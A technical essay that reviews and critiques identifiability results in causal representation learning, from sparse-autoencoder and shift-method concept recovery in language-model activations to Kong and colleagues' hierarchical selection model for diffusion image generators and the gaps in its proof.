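| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
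| Bias in Bios | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.95 |

On Gemma, the shift method beats every sparse autoencoder on all eight data sets, by a wide margin on the correlated languages. On Pythia, the published sparse autoencoder comes within about 0.01 of the shift method on each set of word pairs, and the shift method's scores vary between training runs by several times that amount. On the longer texts, the probe, which uses labels, always does best, so labels are still valuable where they exist.

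These scores are a less direct test of the counting argument than they seem. The language, gender and TruthfulQA sets each have only one varying concept, so there are no mixed concepts to separate. The proposition also assumes one learned variable per varying concept, but the researchers did not know that number for real text and made the encoder as wide as the activations. In a separate comparison, matching the width to the number of concepts gave scores of about 0.99 on the word pairs and 0.93 on TruthfulQA, while wider encoders scored between 0.69 and 0.76.

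Joshi and colleagues measured steering accuracy on held-out pairs that differ in one concept, by how closely the steered activations matched the direction of the real target text's activations. The wider encoders steered more accurately despite their lower MCC. Across methods, though, higher MCC generally went with better steering, and the shift method had its clearest advantage when several or correlated concepts changed. A French direction learned from words for occupations also worked on household objects, whereas directions from sparse autoencoders did no better there than simple baselines. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering was most accurate at the last layer and almost as accurate in the middle layers.

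The researchers also steered Gemma as it wrote. They used gender labels to pick the decoder column most correlated with gender, then added it while the model continued sentences about professions that people associate with men. At strength 1, the output switched to mostly female pronouns, while the published sparse autoencoder required a higher strength. But for a prompt about a physicist working late, two of three continuations still used male pronouns at strength 1, and all three used female ones at strength 2. At strength 5, one reverted to "he" and another began in Japanese with the word for "she", so the vector was evidently changing more than gender at that strength.

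### When each observation depends on few concepts

Sparsity can come from pairs of texts, but also from the way concepts affect individual observations, such as pixels. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022) uses this second kind of sparsity to identify independent latents from unlabelled data, even when the generator is nonlinear.

Suppose three microphones record three animals, and each microphone picks up a different two of them. Any two microphones then have exactly one animal in common. Zheng and colleagues similarly require that each latent be the only shared parent of some set of observed variables, and that the learned generator have no more connections than the true one. In the microphone example, the true generator has six connections, while a model that mixed the animals would usually need all nine possible connections.

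There are exceptions here, as there were with changes of fixed size. If the strength of each connection were constant, a rotation of the animals could turn the three-by-three table of connections into a triangle, which also has six entries, so counting connections would not rule out the mixture. The theorem therefore requires the strengths to vary between samples, so that a mixture cannot cancel a connection in every sample. The main theorem also requires as many observed variables as latents, although the researchers show that a related condition can rule out rotations when there are more observed variables than latents.

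The disc pictures do not meet the structural requirement. A pixel near the disc's edge depends on the disc's size, but also on its brightness, which determines the pixel's shade whenever the disc covers it. So no set of pixels has size as its only shared parent. Zheng and colleagues tested their method on images of triangles, which have the same problem. The method found variables that visibly controlled rotation, width, height and grey level, and the researchers suggest that their conditions may hold in practice. But every pixel that width can affect also depends on grey level, so the success probably has another explanation.

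Zheng and colleagues discuss cases where their own sparsity assumption fails. If all the microphones stand close together, each records nearly every animal. A simple process can also have many connections. For example, every angle in a shadow depends on countless rays of sunlight, even though all the rays act in almost the same way. This is a difficulty for any theory that uses the number of connections to measure how simple an explanation is.

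*Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) also limits the connections between latents and observations, and recovers the pattern of these connections up to a relabelling of the latents. It compares this limit to the minimality and frugality principles of causal discovery.

### When each cause affects few concepts

The influences on concepts can also be sparse. In *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021) consider a video of a tree, a robot and a ball, together with a record of the commands sent to the robot. The latents are the positions of the three objects. A command directly affects only the robot, the robot can push the ball, and nothing moves the tree. If a model mixed the positions of the robot and the tree, its graph of these influences would need extra arrows. The method therefore learns the latents and the graph together,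 with a penalty on the number of arrows.

Its graphical criterion resembles the one for microphones, except that past positions, later positions and commands can all help single out a latent. The criterion holds, for example, whenever each object's position depends on its own past and no two objects influence each other in both directions. The commands may also be interventions with unknown targets. With three latents, for instance, three interventions satisfy the criterion if each affects a different pair.

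Simulations with ten latents show the difference between the two grades of identifiability. Most other methods learned variables that predicted the true latents well with a linear formula, but the individual variables did not match individual latents. With the right penalty, the sparse method's variables matched the latents one-to-one much better. The method often helped even when the data broke some of the assumptions, though the improvement was smaller.

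*Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2024) shows which latents can still be separated when the criterion fails. Where the sparsity comes from commands or interventions, two latents can stay mixed only if everything that affects one also affects the other. But the theory assumes that latents have no causal effects on each other at the same moment. That is reasonable for successive frames of a video, but much less so for a single photograph, in which an animal's species influences its fur.

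Class labels can play the same role as commands. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) compares pictures of sharks and turtles. Both classes involve the ocean, but only sharks are predators with sleek bodies and only turtles have shells. The comparison separates the shark-only concepts, as a group, from the others. Separating "predator" from "sleek body" requires data from another class that has one without the other.

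### Identifying only the concepts that matter

All these methods try to recover every latent that varies, whereas Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, try to recover only a chosen few. They define a basic concept as a direction a in the latent space, and its value for an example with latent vector z as the inner product ⟨a, z⟩. Examples with the same value b lie on a flat surface, ⟨a, z⟩ = b, called an affine subspace. A compound concept such as "small and dark red" fixes several such values, which gives a smaller affine subspace.

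The data consist of one general collection and several filtered ones, such as images in which the objects are approximately dark red. The theory treats filtering as a process with Gaussian noise that favours examples whose concept values are near the chosen ones. The log-probability ratio between a filtered collection and the general one is then a quadratic function of the concept values. Two models that fit all the collections must give the same ratios, and if the filters are varied enough, this fixes each concept's values up to order, shift and scale. The argument requires no sparsity penalty, but it does require a familiar kind of variety: for any two concepts, some filter must involve the first and not the second.

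Typically, n + 2 collections are enough to learn n concepts, however many other latents exist. For five concepts in a 1,000-dimensional space, that means seven collections, whereas earlier theorems would require about 1,000. In simulations with two to four concepts, MCC ranged from 0.86 to 0.98.

This guarantee is better suited to reading concepts than to changing them. A flat surface determines the value of a concept, but some of the many ways to move between surfaces also alter concepts that nobody chose to learn. Rajendran and colleagues argue that averaging the differences between many true and false answers cancels the unwanted movements. This works only if true and false answers do not differ systematically in other ways. Their refined version of this approach raised the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model on TruthfulQA from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for the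 best earlier steering method they tested. It also raised the model's prediction loss more, from 2.16 to 2.61, compared with 2.41 for the earlier method.

### What each result needs from the data

For full recovery, every one of these theorems needs something that involves one concept without another, but the "something" differs.

| Result | What must involve one concept without another | Data required | Other main assumptions |
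|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | A pair of texts | Unlabelled pairs | Activations store concepts linearly; changes vary continuously in size |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2022 | An observed variable, such as a pixel | Unlabelled single examples | Latents are independent; connection strengths vary |
| Lachapelle and colleagues | A command, or a latent at a neighbouring moment | Sequences, or examples with recorded commands | No effects between latents at the same moment |
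| Zheng and colleagues, 2025 | A class | Examples with class labels | Concepts that differ between classes are independent given the class |
| Rajendran and colleagues | A filter | One general and at least n + 1 filtered collections | Concepts are linear in the latent space; filtering noise is Gaussian |

Pairs are the easiest of the richer kinds of data to get, because anyone can form them by drawing two texts at random from a collection. But two random texts may differ in almost everything, and the set V then grows towards the full list of concepts, which may outnumber the activations. The method works best when the paired texts already share a lot, so someone still has to choose the collection carefully.

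Zheng and colleagues' 2022 theorem needs only single unlabelled examples, so it would suit large collections of web images best. But it assumes that the latent variables are independent, and it fails when a concept like brightness affects every pixel that another concept affects. Kong and colleagues instead allow concepts to cause one another and look for sparse connections between layers of concepts.

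## Why model a whole as an effect of its parts?

In most earlier hierarchical models, abstract concepts cause concrete ones. "Bicycle" causes wheels, a frame and handlebars, and these cause the pixels. Kong and colleagues reverse the arrows. In their hierarchical selection model, the wheels, frame and handlebars are the causes, and "bicycle" is an effect of how they are arranged:

V_l := g(V_{l+1})

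V_l stands for the concepts at level l, and lower levels are more abstract. The text prompt is the most abstract level and the image is the most concrete. The selection function g computes each whole from its parts.

### How selection ties parts together

A collider is a variable with two or more arrows pointing into it. Its causes may be independent in general, but they usually become dependent once its value is known. In the Nobel Prize example, this made the relationship between intelligence and schooling more negative among laureates.

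Suppose wheels and frames each come in small, medium and large, and a workshop pairs them at random. All nine pairs are equally common, so knowing the wheel size doesn't help predict the frame size. Suppose also that a pair makes a working bicycle only if the two sizes differ by at most one step, which is true of seven pairs. Among these, the chance of a large frame is 2/7, or about 29%, but it is zero if the wheels are small and 50% if they are large. The two sizes are therefore dependent among working bicycles, even though neither part affects the other.

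"Working bicycle" is a selection variable here because we look only at cases in which it takes certain values. *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (2026) defines a selection mechanism as a causal model plus the requirement that some variables fall within a given set. Kong and colleagues argue that much natural data is selected like this. Photographs, for example, show wheels attached to frames and hardly ever a random scatter of parts.

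To generate an image, the model reverses the selection. It starts from the text and repeatedly draws more concrete concepts that are compatible with the more abstract ones:

Z_l ~ P(Z_l | Z_{l−1})

Z_l stands for the visual concepts at level l. The arrows therefore run from parts to wholes, while generation runs from wholes to parts.

### Counting the arrows

Kong and colleagues prefer the selection model partly because it is simpler. In a top-down model without arrows among the parts, the parts are independent once the concept is known, so the model may generate small wheels with a large frame. Preventing this requires arrows among the parts. The table shows the number of arrows for a bicycle with four parts.

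| Model | Arrows between concept and parts | Arrows among parts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down, parts independent given the concept | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Top-down, every pair of parts connected | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Selection | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The difference in the number of arrows grows with the number of parts. With ten parts, the fully connected top-down model has 55 arrows and the selection model has ten.

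This comparison is not entirely fair, because the selection model draws all the parts together from a joint conditional distribution. A top-down model that did the same would also keep the wheels attached. If we treated the four parts as a single variable, either model would need only one arrow, but neither could separate the parts.

The selection model also moves some of the complexity from the graph into the function g. If each of the four parts has two possible values, there are 16 configurations. The fully connected top-down model needs 15 probabilities to describe bicycles. The selection model needs four, one per part, plus a rule for which configurations count as a bicycle, so it is simpler if the rule is short. But the four probabilities fix how common each permitted configuration is relative to the others, and real bicycles may not match those relative frequencies.

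A top-down model can also avoid the extra arrows by using a more detailed concept. In the workshop example, let the concept have three values:

- "Compact" bicycles have small or medium wheels and, independently, a small or medium frame.
- "Full-size" bicycles have large wheels and a medium or large frame.
- "Hybrid" bicycles have medium wheels and a large frame.

If these types make up 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 of bicycles, and the options within each type are equally likely, the model reproduces the seven pairs exactly. It has two arrows, like the selection model, but its concept has more states.

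The selection model's missing arrows are also hard to test. Forster and colleagues defended frugality by arguing that each missing arrow corresponds to an independence that data could contradict. In the selection model, the missing arrows among the parts imply independence before selection, in a population of randomly assembled parts for which we have no images. A four-arrow selection graph can even fit every possible distribution of the parts if the concept has enough states. Larger graphs do make testable predictions. For example, if a bicycle and a tree share no parts, the bicycle's parts should be independent of the tree's parts once both concepts are known.

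Limiting the number of states would make the comparison more meaningful. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) does this when it applies selection models to the reasoning of language models. It requires each selection variable to use as few states as possible while keeping all the information that its parts carry about the rest of the text. Kong and colleagues' visual concepts are continuous, so they have no such limit. For images, the count of arrows is a reason to consider the selection model, but does not show that it is true.

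### The earlier model, in which wholes cause parts

A year earlier, much of the same team took the top-down approach in *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2024). They explain the dependence between a dog's eyes and its fur by a higher-level concept, the dog's breed, which causes both. This resembles the detailed bicycle concept above, since a hidden variable with enough states replaces arrows among the parts.

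The model generates an image as x = g(d, c), where g is now the image generator, d contains discrete concepts such as the shape of an ear, and c contains continuous attributes such as lighting and angle. The first theorem shows that d can be recovered from images alone. For any fixed d, varying c produces a connected set of images. Because g is invertible, the sets for different values of d cannot overlap, and under the theorem's continuity conditions they are fully separate. A learner with unlimited data could therefore tell which set an image belongs to.

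This identifies the overall setting of d, but not its individual concepts. To separate them, the theorem requires that, for any two concepts, each affects at least one observed variable that the other does not. This is weaker than the only-shared-parent condition in Zheng and colleagues' 2022 theorem. Other general conditions rule out redundant concepts and states.

The assumption that the clouds are separate is a strong one for photographs. Ears vary continuously from pointed to floppy, so the clouds for the two shapes may well touch. The theorem also leaves the continuous attributes, such as lighting, unidentified.

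The second part of the theory recovers the higher levels from the joint probabilities of the lower ones. The probabilities of the nine wheel and frame pairs form a three-by-three table. If wheels and frame are independent given a hidden concept, this table is a sum of simpler tables, one for each state of the concept, and in each of these the two parts are independent. The smallest number of such tables that can add up to the original is called its non-negative rank. For the working bicycles it is three, so a hidden concept that explains the dependence between wheels and frame needs at least three states. Kong and colleagues prove that this rank equals the smallest number of states among the variables that separate two groups of concepts in the graph. Their algorithm can locate the hidden concepts by computing the rank for many groups.

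This works only for certain graphs. Besides faithfulness, the theorem requires each hidden concept to have enough children with no other parents and enough other neighbours, and it adds a condition for cases where two concepts share effects. It also requires that no hidden concept belong to a triangle of three variables that are all directly connected. A hidden "bicycle" concept with arrows to wheels and frame, plus an arrow from wheels to frame, would form such a triangle, so the theory does not cover the ten-arrow graph.

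Even when the conditions hold, the theorem recovers the graph only up to Markov equivalence, after merging some redundant concepts. Markov-equivalent graphs imply the same independences, but some of their arrows may point in different directions.

The researchers tested the method on artificial data with two-valued concepts and randomly chosen probabilities. They scored the recovered arrows with F1, which combines the share of recovered arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that the method finds. A perfect score is 1.

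| Test | 2024 method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Nine graphs with continuous observations | 0.93–0.98 | 0.63–0.69 |
| Seven graphs with the lowest-level concepts given | 0.73–1.00 | 0.00–0.63 |

The baseline in the first test cannot handle higher-level concepts, and the one in the second assumes linear relationships, so much of the gap reflects a mismatch between the baselines and the data. The tests still show that the algorithm can recover a hierarchy in practice, even though the researchers replaced the non-negative rank with the ordinary rank, which is much easier to compute. These results do not show that photographs have such a hierarchy.

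### Does more noise mean more abstraction?

To connect the theory with real image generators, Kong and colleagues proposed in 2024 that noise levels in a diffusion model correspond to levels of the concept hierarchy. Heavy noise hides the texture of sand but may leave the outline of a beach. A network restoring a very noisy image can therefore rely only on abstract concepts, while at low noise it can use details. The researchers call the connection intuitive and say their theory does not directly give guarantees for diffusion models.

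They tested the idea in Stable Diffusion 1.4 by changing the prompt partway through the 50 denoising steps. Starting from a prompt about a cartoon tree, they added "dog" at step 0, 5 or 15, and a dog appeared only when the word was there from the start. Wide eyes appeared when "wide eyes" was added at step 0 or 5, so they concluded that "dog" is the higher-level concept. In another test, the picture showed both a sketch style and wide eyes when the prompt introduced the style first, but lost the sketch style when the eyes came first.

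These examples fit the hypothesis, but also a simpler one, that early steps determine whatever covers a large area. A sketch style affects the whole picture, but wide eyes are not a part of a sketch style. A better test would separate size from abstraction. A distant bird is a whole object that covers few pixels, while the texture of a lawn is a detail that covers many. If noise level corresponds to abstraction, the bird should be determined before the texture.

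Kong and colleagues kept the hypothesis in 2025 and built it into their procedure. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, they assign timestep 899 to high-level concepts, 500 to the middle level and 100 to details. Their later measurements of how widely features spread across an image at these timesteps also leave it unclear whether the features differ in size or in abstraction.

### What changed in 2025

The new theory differs from its predecessor in more than the direction of the arrows.

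| | 2024 | 2025, for images |
|---|---|---|
| Role of a higher-level concept | Common cause of its parts | Collider, caused by its parts |
| Visual concepts | Discrete | Continuous |
| Data | Images alone | Images with text |
| Main condition on the graph | Enough children and neighbours, no triangles | A distinctive pattern of connections for each concept |
| Result for the higher levels | Graph up to Markov equivalence | Component-wise identifiability at every level |

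Continuous concepts suit attributes such as the shape of an ear, and they remove the need for separate clusters of images. But the theory then requires text that varies enough to distinguish the most abstract visual concepts. The earlier proofs do not apply because they assume that higher-level concepts are common causes.

### What happens when someone steers an effect?

Reversing the arrows creates a problem for control. In a causal graph, intervening on a variable cuts the arrows pointing into it, so the intervention can change the variable's effects but not its causes. Forcing a thermometer to show 30 degrees does not warm the room. If "cat" is an effect of ears, eyes and fur, then setting "cat" should not change the ears, eyes or fur.

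In the workshop example, intervening on the "working bicycle" label gives a different result from selecting by it. If someone sticks the label on every pair, whether or not it fits, all nine pairs are still equally common, and a third of the pairs with small wheels have a large frame. If we instead select only the pairs that fit, none of those with small wheels has a large frame.

Kong and colleagues' steering experiments look like selection, but the results are what the older, top-down graph would predict. Steering a feature they call "Full face" changed the cat's whole facial structure and fur pattern, while steering an "Eye" feature changed only the eyes. They describe both edits as interventions and the features as "causal levers" of the generative process. If the eyes are among the causes of the face, an intervention on the face should not change them.

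The 2024 experiments at least tested the graph in the direction of its arrows, from wholes to parts. The researchers changed "a dog" to "a big dog" in a prompt, saw that the eyes changed and a tree's branches did not, and drew an arrow from dog to eyes. This was weak evidence, since a bigger dog normally has bigger eyes whatever the causal graph. In the 2025 work, the arrows run from parts to wholes, but the main demonstration still changes a whole and looks for changes in its parts.

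One possible reply is that the 2025 paper describes the selection hierarchy as a constraint on natural data, not on the generator's computation. On this reading, there are two causal systems. Parts cause wholes in the world, by hypothesis, while the diffusion model computes features at timestep 899 before those at timestep 100. Changing an early feature can therefore change later ones, so steering is a real intervention on the model's computation. But a later change to the eyes cannot alter the face feature the network has already computed, so the arrows from parts to wholes do not describe the order of computation.

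Another reply treats steering as a change in the selection criterion. Kong and colleagues write that higher-level variables "control and select" the configuration of lower-level ones. On this reading, steering "Full face" makes the generator produce parts that suit a different face, which explains why the eyes and fur change together. This is close to what a user editing a picture wants. However, it conditions on the face rather than intervening on it, and it can also introduce other features that tend to accompany the new face.

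Research on causal abstraction, which Kong and colleagues cite, studies when a change to a high-level variable can stand for some change to the low-level variables that determine it. Changing the face could then still be called an intervention, because it would mean changing the eyes, ears and fur so that they form the new face. Many combinations of parts may form the same face, so the intervention needs a rule for choosing among them. The conditional distribution P(Z_l | Z_{l−1}) can supply one.

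All three readings explain the steering results, but none relies on them as evidence that parts cause wholes. To plan an edit, a user needs to know which parts are connected to a whole and how they vary with it, but not the direction of the arrows between them.

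## What does the theorem for images prove?

Kong and colleagues' main theorem for images is that, under four conditions, a model that fits captioned images perfectly and links each concept to few enough parts must have the right concepts at every level of the hierarchy. Their arrows run from parts to wholes, so a concept's parents are its parts and its children are the wholes it belongs to. The text is at the top as a set of caption variables D, which are effects of the most abstract visual concepts.

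### The four conditions

Kong and colleagues require the following of the true model:

- Informativeness: for each level l, X = g_l(Z_l, ε_l), where X is the image, g_l is a smooth function with a smooth inverse, and ε_l is independent noise. The image therefore determines the value of every concept.
- Smooth density: the distribution of the parts given the wholes, p(z_{l+1} | z_l), is smooth.
- Sufficient variability: let Z be a concept with n parts, whose values are z̃ = (z̃₁, …, z̃ₙ), and let w(z̃, z) be the list of slopes ∂ log p(z̃ | z)/∂z̃ᵢ. At every z̃ there must be n + 1 values of Z, from z⁽⁰⁾ to z⁽ⁿ⁾, for which the n differences w(z̃, z⁽ᵏ⁾) − w(z̃, z⁽⁰⁾) are linearly independent.
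- Sparse connectivity: for each part Z̃, some set of the wholes it belongs to has only that part in common, so that ⋂ Pa(Z) = {Z̃}, where Pa(Z) means the parents of Z.

The variability condition ensures that the whole carries information about every possible change in its parts. Each value of the whole makes some arrangements of the parts more likely and others less likely. If some combined change in the parts never altered these relative likelihoods, the whole would carry no information about that change, and a learner could mix the parts along it.

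Khemakhem and colleagues needed 2n + 1 values of a label to separate n concepts, and they could separate individual concepts because they assumed the concepts were independent given the label. In a selection model, the parts depend on one another once the whole is known, so that assumption does not hold. Here n + 1 values are enough because the condition only has to identify the parts as a group.

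The theorem must instead rely on sparse connectivity to separate the concepts. This condition, which Kong and colleagues identify with causal minimality, has the same form as the one Zheng and colleagues placed on pixels in 2022, except that it applies to wholes rather than observed variables.

### The theorem

Suppose the true model meets all four conditions. Suppose a learned model meets the first two, generates the same data distribution, and obeys the limit

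n(Pa(Ẑ)) ≤ n(Pa(Z))

where n(·) counts parents and Ẑ is the learned concept that corresponds to Z. Then every learned visual concept, at every level, is an invertible function of exactly one true concept.

The theorem is about pairs of images and captions, although its published statement requires the two models to agree only on P(X), the distribution of images. The proof begins by equating the distributions of images given the captions, which is a stronger requirement. Agreement on images alone would not be enough, because only variation in the captions can separate the most abstract visual concepts.

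### The proof, with three concepts

Suppose pictures of dogs vary in three abstract concepts, the ears, the fur and the muzzle. Caption variable A has the ears and fur as parents, B has the fur and muzzle, and C has the ears and muzzle. Each caption variable needs at least three values. For example, A might be the choice between "dog", "puppy" and "furball", where floppier ears make "puppy" more likely and longer fur makes "furball" more likely.

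The proof starts by finding the group of concepts that each caption variable touches. Both the true and the learned model can recover their variables from the image, so the true concepts z are a smooth function of the learned variables ẑ. The densities of z and ẑ then differ only by a factor that describes how this function stretches space, and the factor is the same for every caption. Comparing two values of A, a and a⁰, cancels it, along with everything else that does not involve A:

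log p(z₁, z₂ | a) − log p(z₁, z₂ | a⁰) = log p̂(ẑ_A | a) − log p̂(ẑ_A | a⁰)

Here ẑ_A stands for the learned parents of A. Suppose a learned variable that is not one of them changes. The right-hand side stays the same, so the left-hand side must too. If the change moved the ears or the fur, that movement would have to leave the left-hand side the same for every value of A, which the variability condition rules out. With three values of A, there are two independent equations for two unknown slopes, and the only solution is zero for both. The ears and fur therefore depend only on the learned parents of A.

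A smooth function cannot recover two freely varying concepts from a single number, so A has at least two learned parents, and the limit allows at most two. The learned group is then an invertible function of the true group {ears, fur}, which is called block identifiability.

Next, the learner counts the variables that respond when A and B vary together. These are the variables connected to A, B or both, so the count is the size of the union of two parent sets. The inclusion–exclusion rule then gives the sizes of the intersections, for example |A ∩ B| = |A| + |B| − |A ∪ B|.

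| Caption variables | Size of union | Size of intersection | Shared concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 | Fur |
| B and C | 3 | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 | Muzzle |
| A and C | 3 | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 | Ears |
| A, B and C | 3 | 3 − 6 + 3 = 0 | None |

These counts reveal which caption variables connect to how many concepts, so they recover the graph between text and concepts up to a relabelling.

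Intersecting the groups then isolates single concepts. The fur belongs to A's group, so it depends only on the learned parents of A. It also belongs to B's group, so it can depend only on learned parents that A and B share, and the table shows exactly one. The same reasoning isolates the ears and the muzzle. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (2023) contains a general rule of this kind: when two groups of concepts are block-identified, their intersection can be too.

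Finally, the proof repeats the argument one level down, using the ears, fur and muzzle variables in place of the caption variables to identify the parts of each. The learner may have stretched or reversed the scale of the fur variable, but this doesn't affect the argument, because fixing the learned value still picks out the same pictures as fixing the true one. Continuing in this way would identify every level down to the image.

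### An independence that selection removes

Kong and colleagues assume in their proof that the concepts a caption variable is not connected to are independent of one another, of the caption variable and of the concepts it is connected to. For A, this means that the muzzle must be independent of the ears and fur. But B is a selection variable over fur and muzzle, so if the collection contains only some values of B, long fur may be correlated with a short muzzle. A caption of "furball" then also changes the distribution of the muzzle, although A is not connected to it, so the assumption fails in the kind of model the theorem covers.

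The argument needs only a weaker assumption, that A gives no further information about the muzzle once the ears and fur are known. The graph implies this because the ears and fur are A's only causes. The term p(z₃ | z₁, z₂) is then the same for every value of A, so it cancels when we take the differences between captions in the equation above, even if the muzzle depends on the fur.

The repair can fail if a second selection makes the caption variables depend on each other. If someone assembling the collection keeps only certain combinations of A and C, then A carries information about C, and through C about the muzzle, even when the ears and fur are known. Anyone applying the theorem to filtered web images would have to include the filter in the graph.

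The step that intersects the groups relies on a similar assumption. Kong and colleagues cite a lemma from *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2023), a theory of networks that hide part of an image and learn to rebuild it from the rest. In that theory, the information found only in the hidden part must be independent of everything in the visible part. The dogs' ears and muzzle need not be independent in this way. But the argument above for the fur does not need the lemma, because both groups consist of variables from the same learned model. The dependence that selection creates therefore undermines the written proof more than the result for a single level.

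### Knights, horses and handlebars

If two concepts always share the same children, no intersection can contain one without the other. Kong and colleagues give the example of "Knight" and "Horse". If the two always occur together, a model learns them as one fused concept. The theorem then gives only block identifiability, meaning the two learned variables may be any invertible mixture of knight and horse.

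They add that learning knight and horse separately requires data that break the correlation between them. Such data are necessary but not sufficient. Suppose a collection also contains horses without riders, and a single caption variable distinguishes "knight on horse", "horse alone" and "empty field". Knight and horse no longer always occur together, but this variable still has both as parents, so sparse connectivity fails. The text also needs separate variables for knight and horse. The theorem takes the division of the text into variables as given, but real captions do not come with one.

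Separation in only one direction is also not enough. If one caption variable depends on the sizes of both the knight and the horse, and another depends only on the horse's size, a learned model can replace the knight's size with the sum of the two sizes without exceeding the limit on parents. The same problem arose with pairs of texts that changed either language alone or language and gender together.

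Sparse connectivity holds for a whole level when no concept's set of children lies inside another concept's set. If wheels, frame and handlebars belong only to "bicycle", all three have the same single child, so the condition fails and the theorem cannot separate them. The same problem arises in any tree-shaped hierarchy, where each part belongs to one whole, if a whole has several parts. Yet such a hierarchy has only one arrow per part, the fewest possible without leaving a part unconnected. So the condition called minimality requires parts to be shared among wholes in different combinations, as well as favouring fewer arrows.

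Cars share wheels with bicycles but have no handlebars, which helps to isolate the wheels. Isolating the handlebars is harder, because scooters and motorcycles, which also have handlebars, have wheels too. A jet ski would work because it has handlebars but no wheels.

But a few wholes can separate many parts. Sperner's theorem from combinatorics implies that three children can satisfy the condition for at most three parents, four children for six, and ten for 252. To reach 252, each of the ten children must have 126 parents. The variability condition then requires each child to take at least 127 values.

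### When a whole varies in too few ways

A caption variable with two values gives only one difference vector, so it meets the variability condition only if it has a single parent. More generally, a variable with K values can have at most K − 1 parents. A "bicycle" variable whose only values are present and absent therefore cannot have wheels, frame and handlebars as parents, since three parents require at least four values. A variable for the main noun has many values and might have several parents. But if every caption variable recorded only whether a certain word was present, each could have only one concept as a parent, and every top-level concept would need its own caption variable. The intersections would then be unnecessary, because the captions would already label each concept separately.

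Continuous variables have unlimited values, but they can fail in another way. Suppose each picture comes with three numerical ratings in place of the caption variables. The concepts x₁, x₂ and x₃ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and each rating is the sum of two concepts plus independent Gaussian noise:

y₁ = x₁ + x₂ + e₁, y₂ = x₂ + x₃ + e₂, y₃ = x₁ + x₃ + e₃

The parent sets are {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3}, as with the dogs, so sparse connectivity holds. But y₁ depends only on the sum of x₁ and x₂. If one rises and the other falls by the same amount, the distribution of y₁ does not change. All its difference vectors point in the direction (1, 1), so they fail the condition, which requires two directions.

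A learner can take advantage of this. Define

w₁ = (x₁ − x₂ + x₃)/√3, w₂ = (x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃)/√6, w₃ = (x₁ − x₃)/√2

These are rotated axes, like those of the disc pictures, so they are again independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Rounded to two decimals, the ratings become

y₁ = 1.22w₂ + 0.71w₃ + e₁, y₂ = 1.22w₂ − 0.71w₃ + e₂, y₃ = 1.15w₁ + 0.82w₂ + e₃

Each rating still has exactly two parents. The rotated model fits perfectly, stays within the limit and has the same number of arrows as the true model, so counting arrows gives no reason to prefer the true one. Yet each variable in the rotated model mixes at least two true concepts.

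This particular rotation is possible because the distributions are Gaussian, and with other distributions a learner might find the concepts another way. But the variability condition fails whenever a whole depends on two or more parts through a single number, whatever the distributions. To meet the condition, a whole must depend on its parts in separate ways. For example, its typical value could depend on one part and its spread on another. Kong and colleagues describe the condition more loosely, as lower-level concepts responding in distinct ways to changes in a higher-level one, such as doors and wheels to a change of car. The example of sums with noise shows that this informal version is more plausible than the formal one.

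### A limit that refers to the unknown truth

Checking the limit on parents requires comparing the learned model with the true model, which nobody has. The proof suggests a way to meet the limit without that comparison. When the variability condition holds, any model that fits perfectly has at least as many parents for each concept as the true model. A learner could therefore choose a model with the fewest arrows among those that fit perfectly. The true model has the minimum number of parents for every concept at once, so the chosen model must give each concept the same number. In this setting, looking for the simplest model that fits is justified.

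However, this only works with perfect fit. With finite data, removing a weak connection makes the fit slightly worse, but so does random variation in training. Someone must therefore decide how much loss of fit justifies keeping a connection. If the penalty on connections is too strong, the learner drops real ones and no longer fits the data, so the theorem does not apply. If the penalty is too weak, the learner may keep extra connections, which make the groups too large to isolate single concepts.

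### Can a whole be a function of its parts?

Kong and colleagues define each higher-level concept as a function of its parts, V_l := g(V_{l+1}), with no noise. Taken literally, this definition conflicts with three of their assumptions.

If the parts determine the whole exactly, they may have no smooth density once the whole is fixed. Suppose the width of a face is exactly the sum of the widths of its left and right halves. For a given total, every pair of half-widths lies on a line. A line has no area, so the pairs have no density over the plane at all. If the whole is discrete, such as a word that applies to some arrangements of parts and not to others, a density exists but can drop abruptly to zero where the word stops applying.

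The variability condition also fails, because it compares at least two values of the whole at the same arrangement of parts, and under a deterministic function each arrangement is compatible with only one value.

Causal faithfulness also fails. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives the example of a graph X → Y → Z, where Y is a function of X. Because X determines Y, Y and Z are independent given X, which the graph does not imply. The PC algorithm therefore removes the edge between Y and Z. It also removes any edge between X and Z, because they are independent given Y. If X is the parts of a face, Y the face and Z a caption variable, the algorithm leaves the caption connected to neither the face nor its parts.

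No step in the identifiability proof uses faithfulness directly, so this failure mostly affects the later step of connecting concepts across levels. The difficulty can also arise when one variable is only nearly a function of others. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) says that nearly deterministic relationships are to be expected among variables that are almost indistinguishable, such as measurements at neighbouring points on a grid. Features of neighbouring image regions may well behave the same way.

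Adding noise would remove the determinism by letting the parts make a certain whole likely without determining it, but the informativeness condition forbids this for visual concepts. The condition requires the image to determine a face exactly. In the model's generating process, the image depends on the face only through the face's parts, so it cannot contain any information about the face that the parts lack. The parts must therefore determine the face exactly too. Noise is reasonable for captions, though, since people describe the same picture in different words.

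Therefore, no hierarchy with two or more visual levels can satisfy all four conditions as written. Informativeness makes the upper level a function of the lower one, which variability rules out. The theorem's conclusion about such hierarchies is validly derived, but there are none to which it applies.

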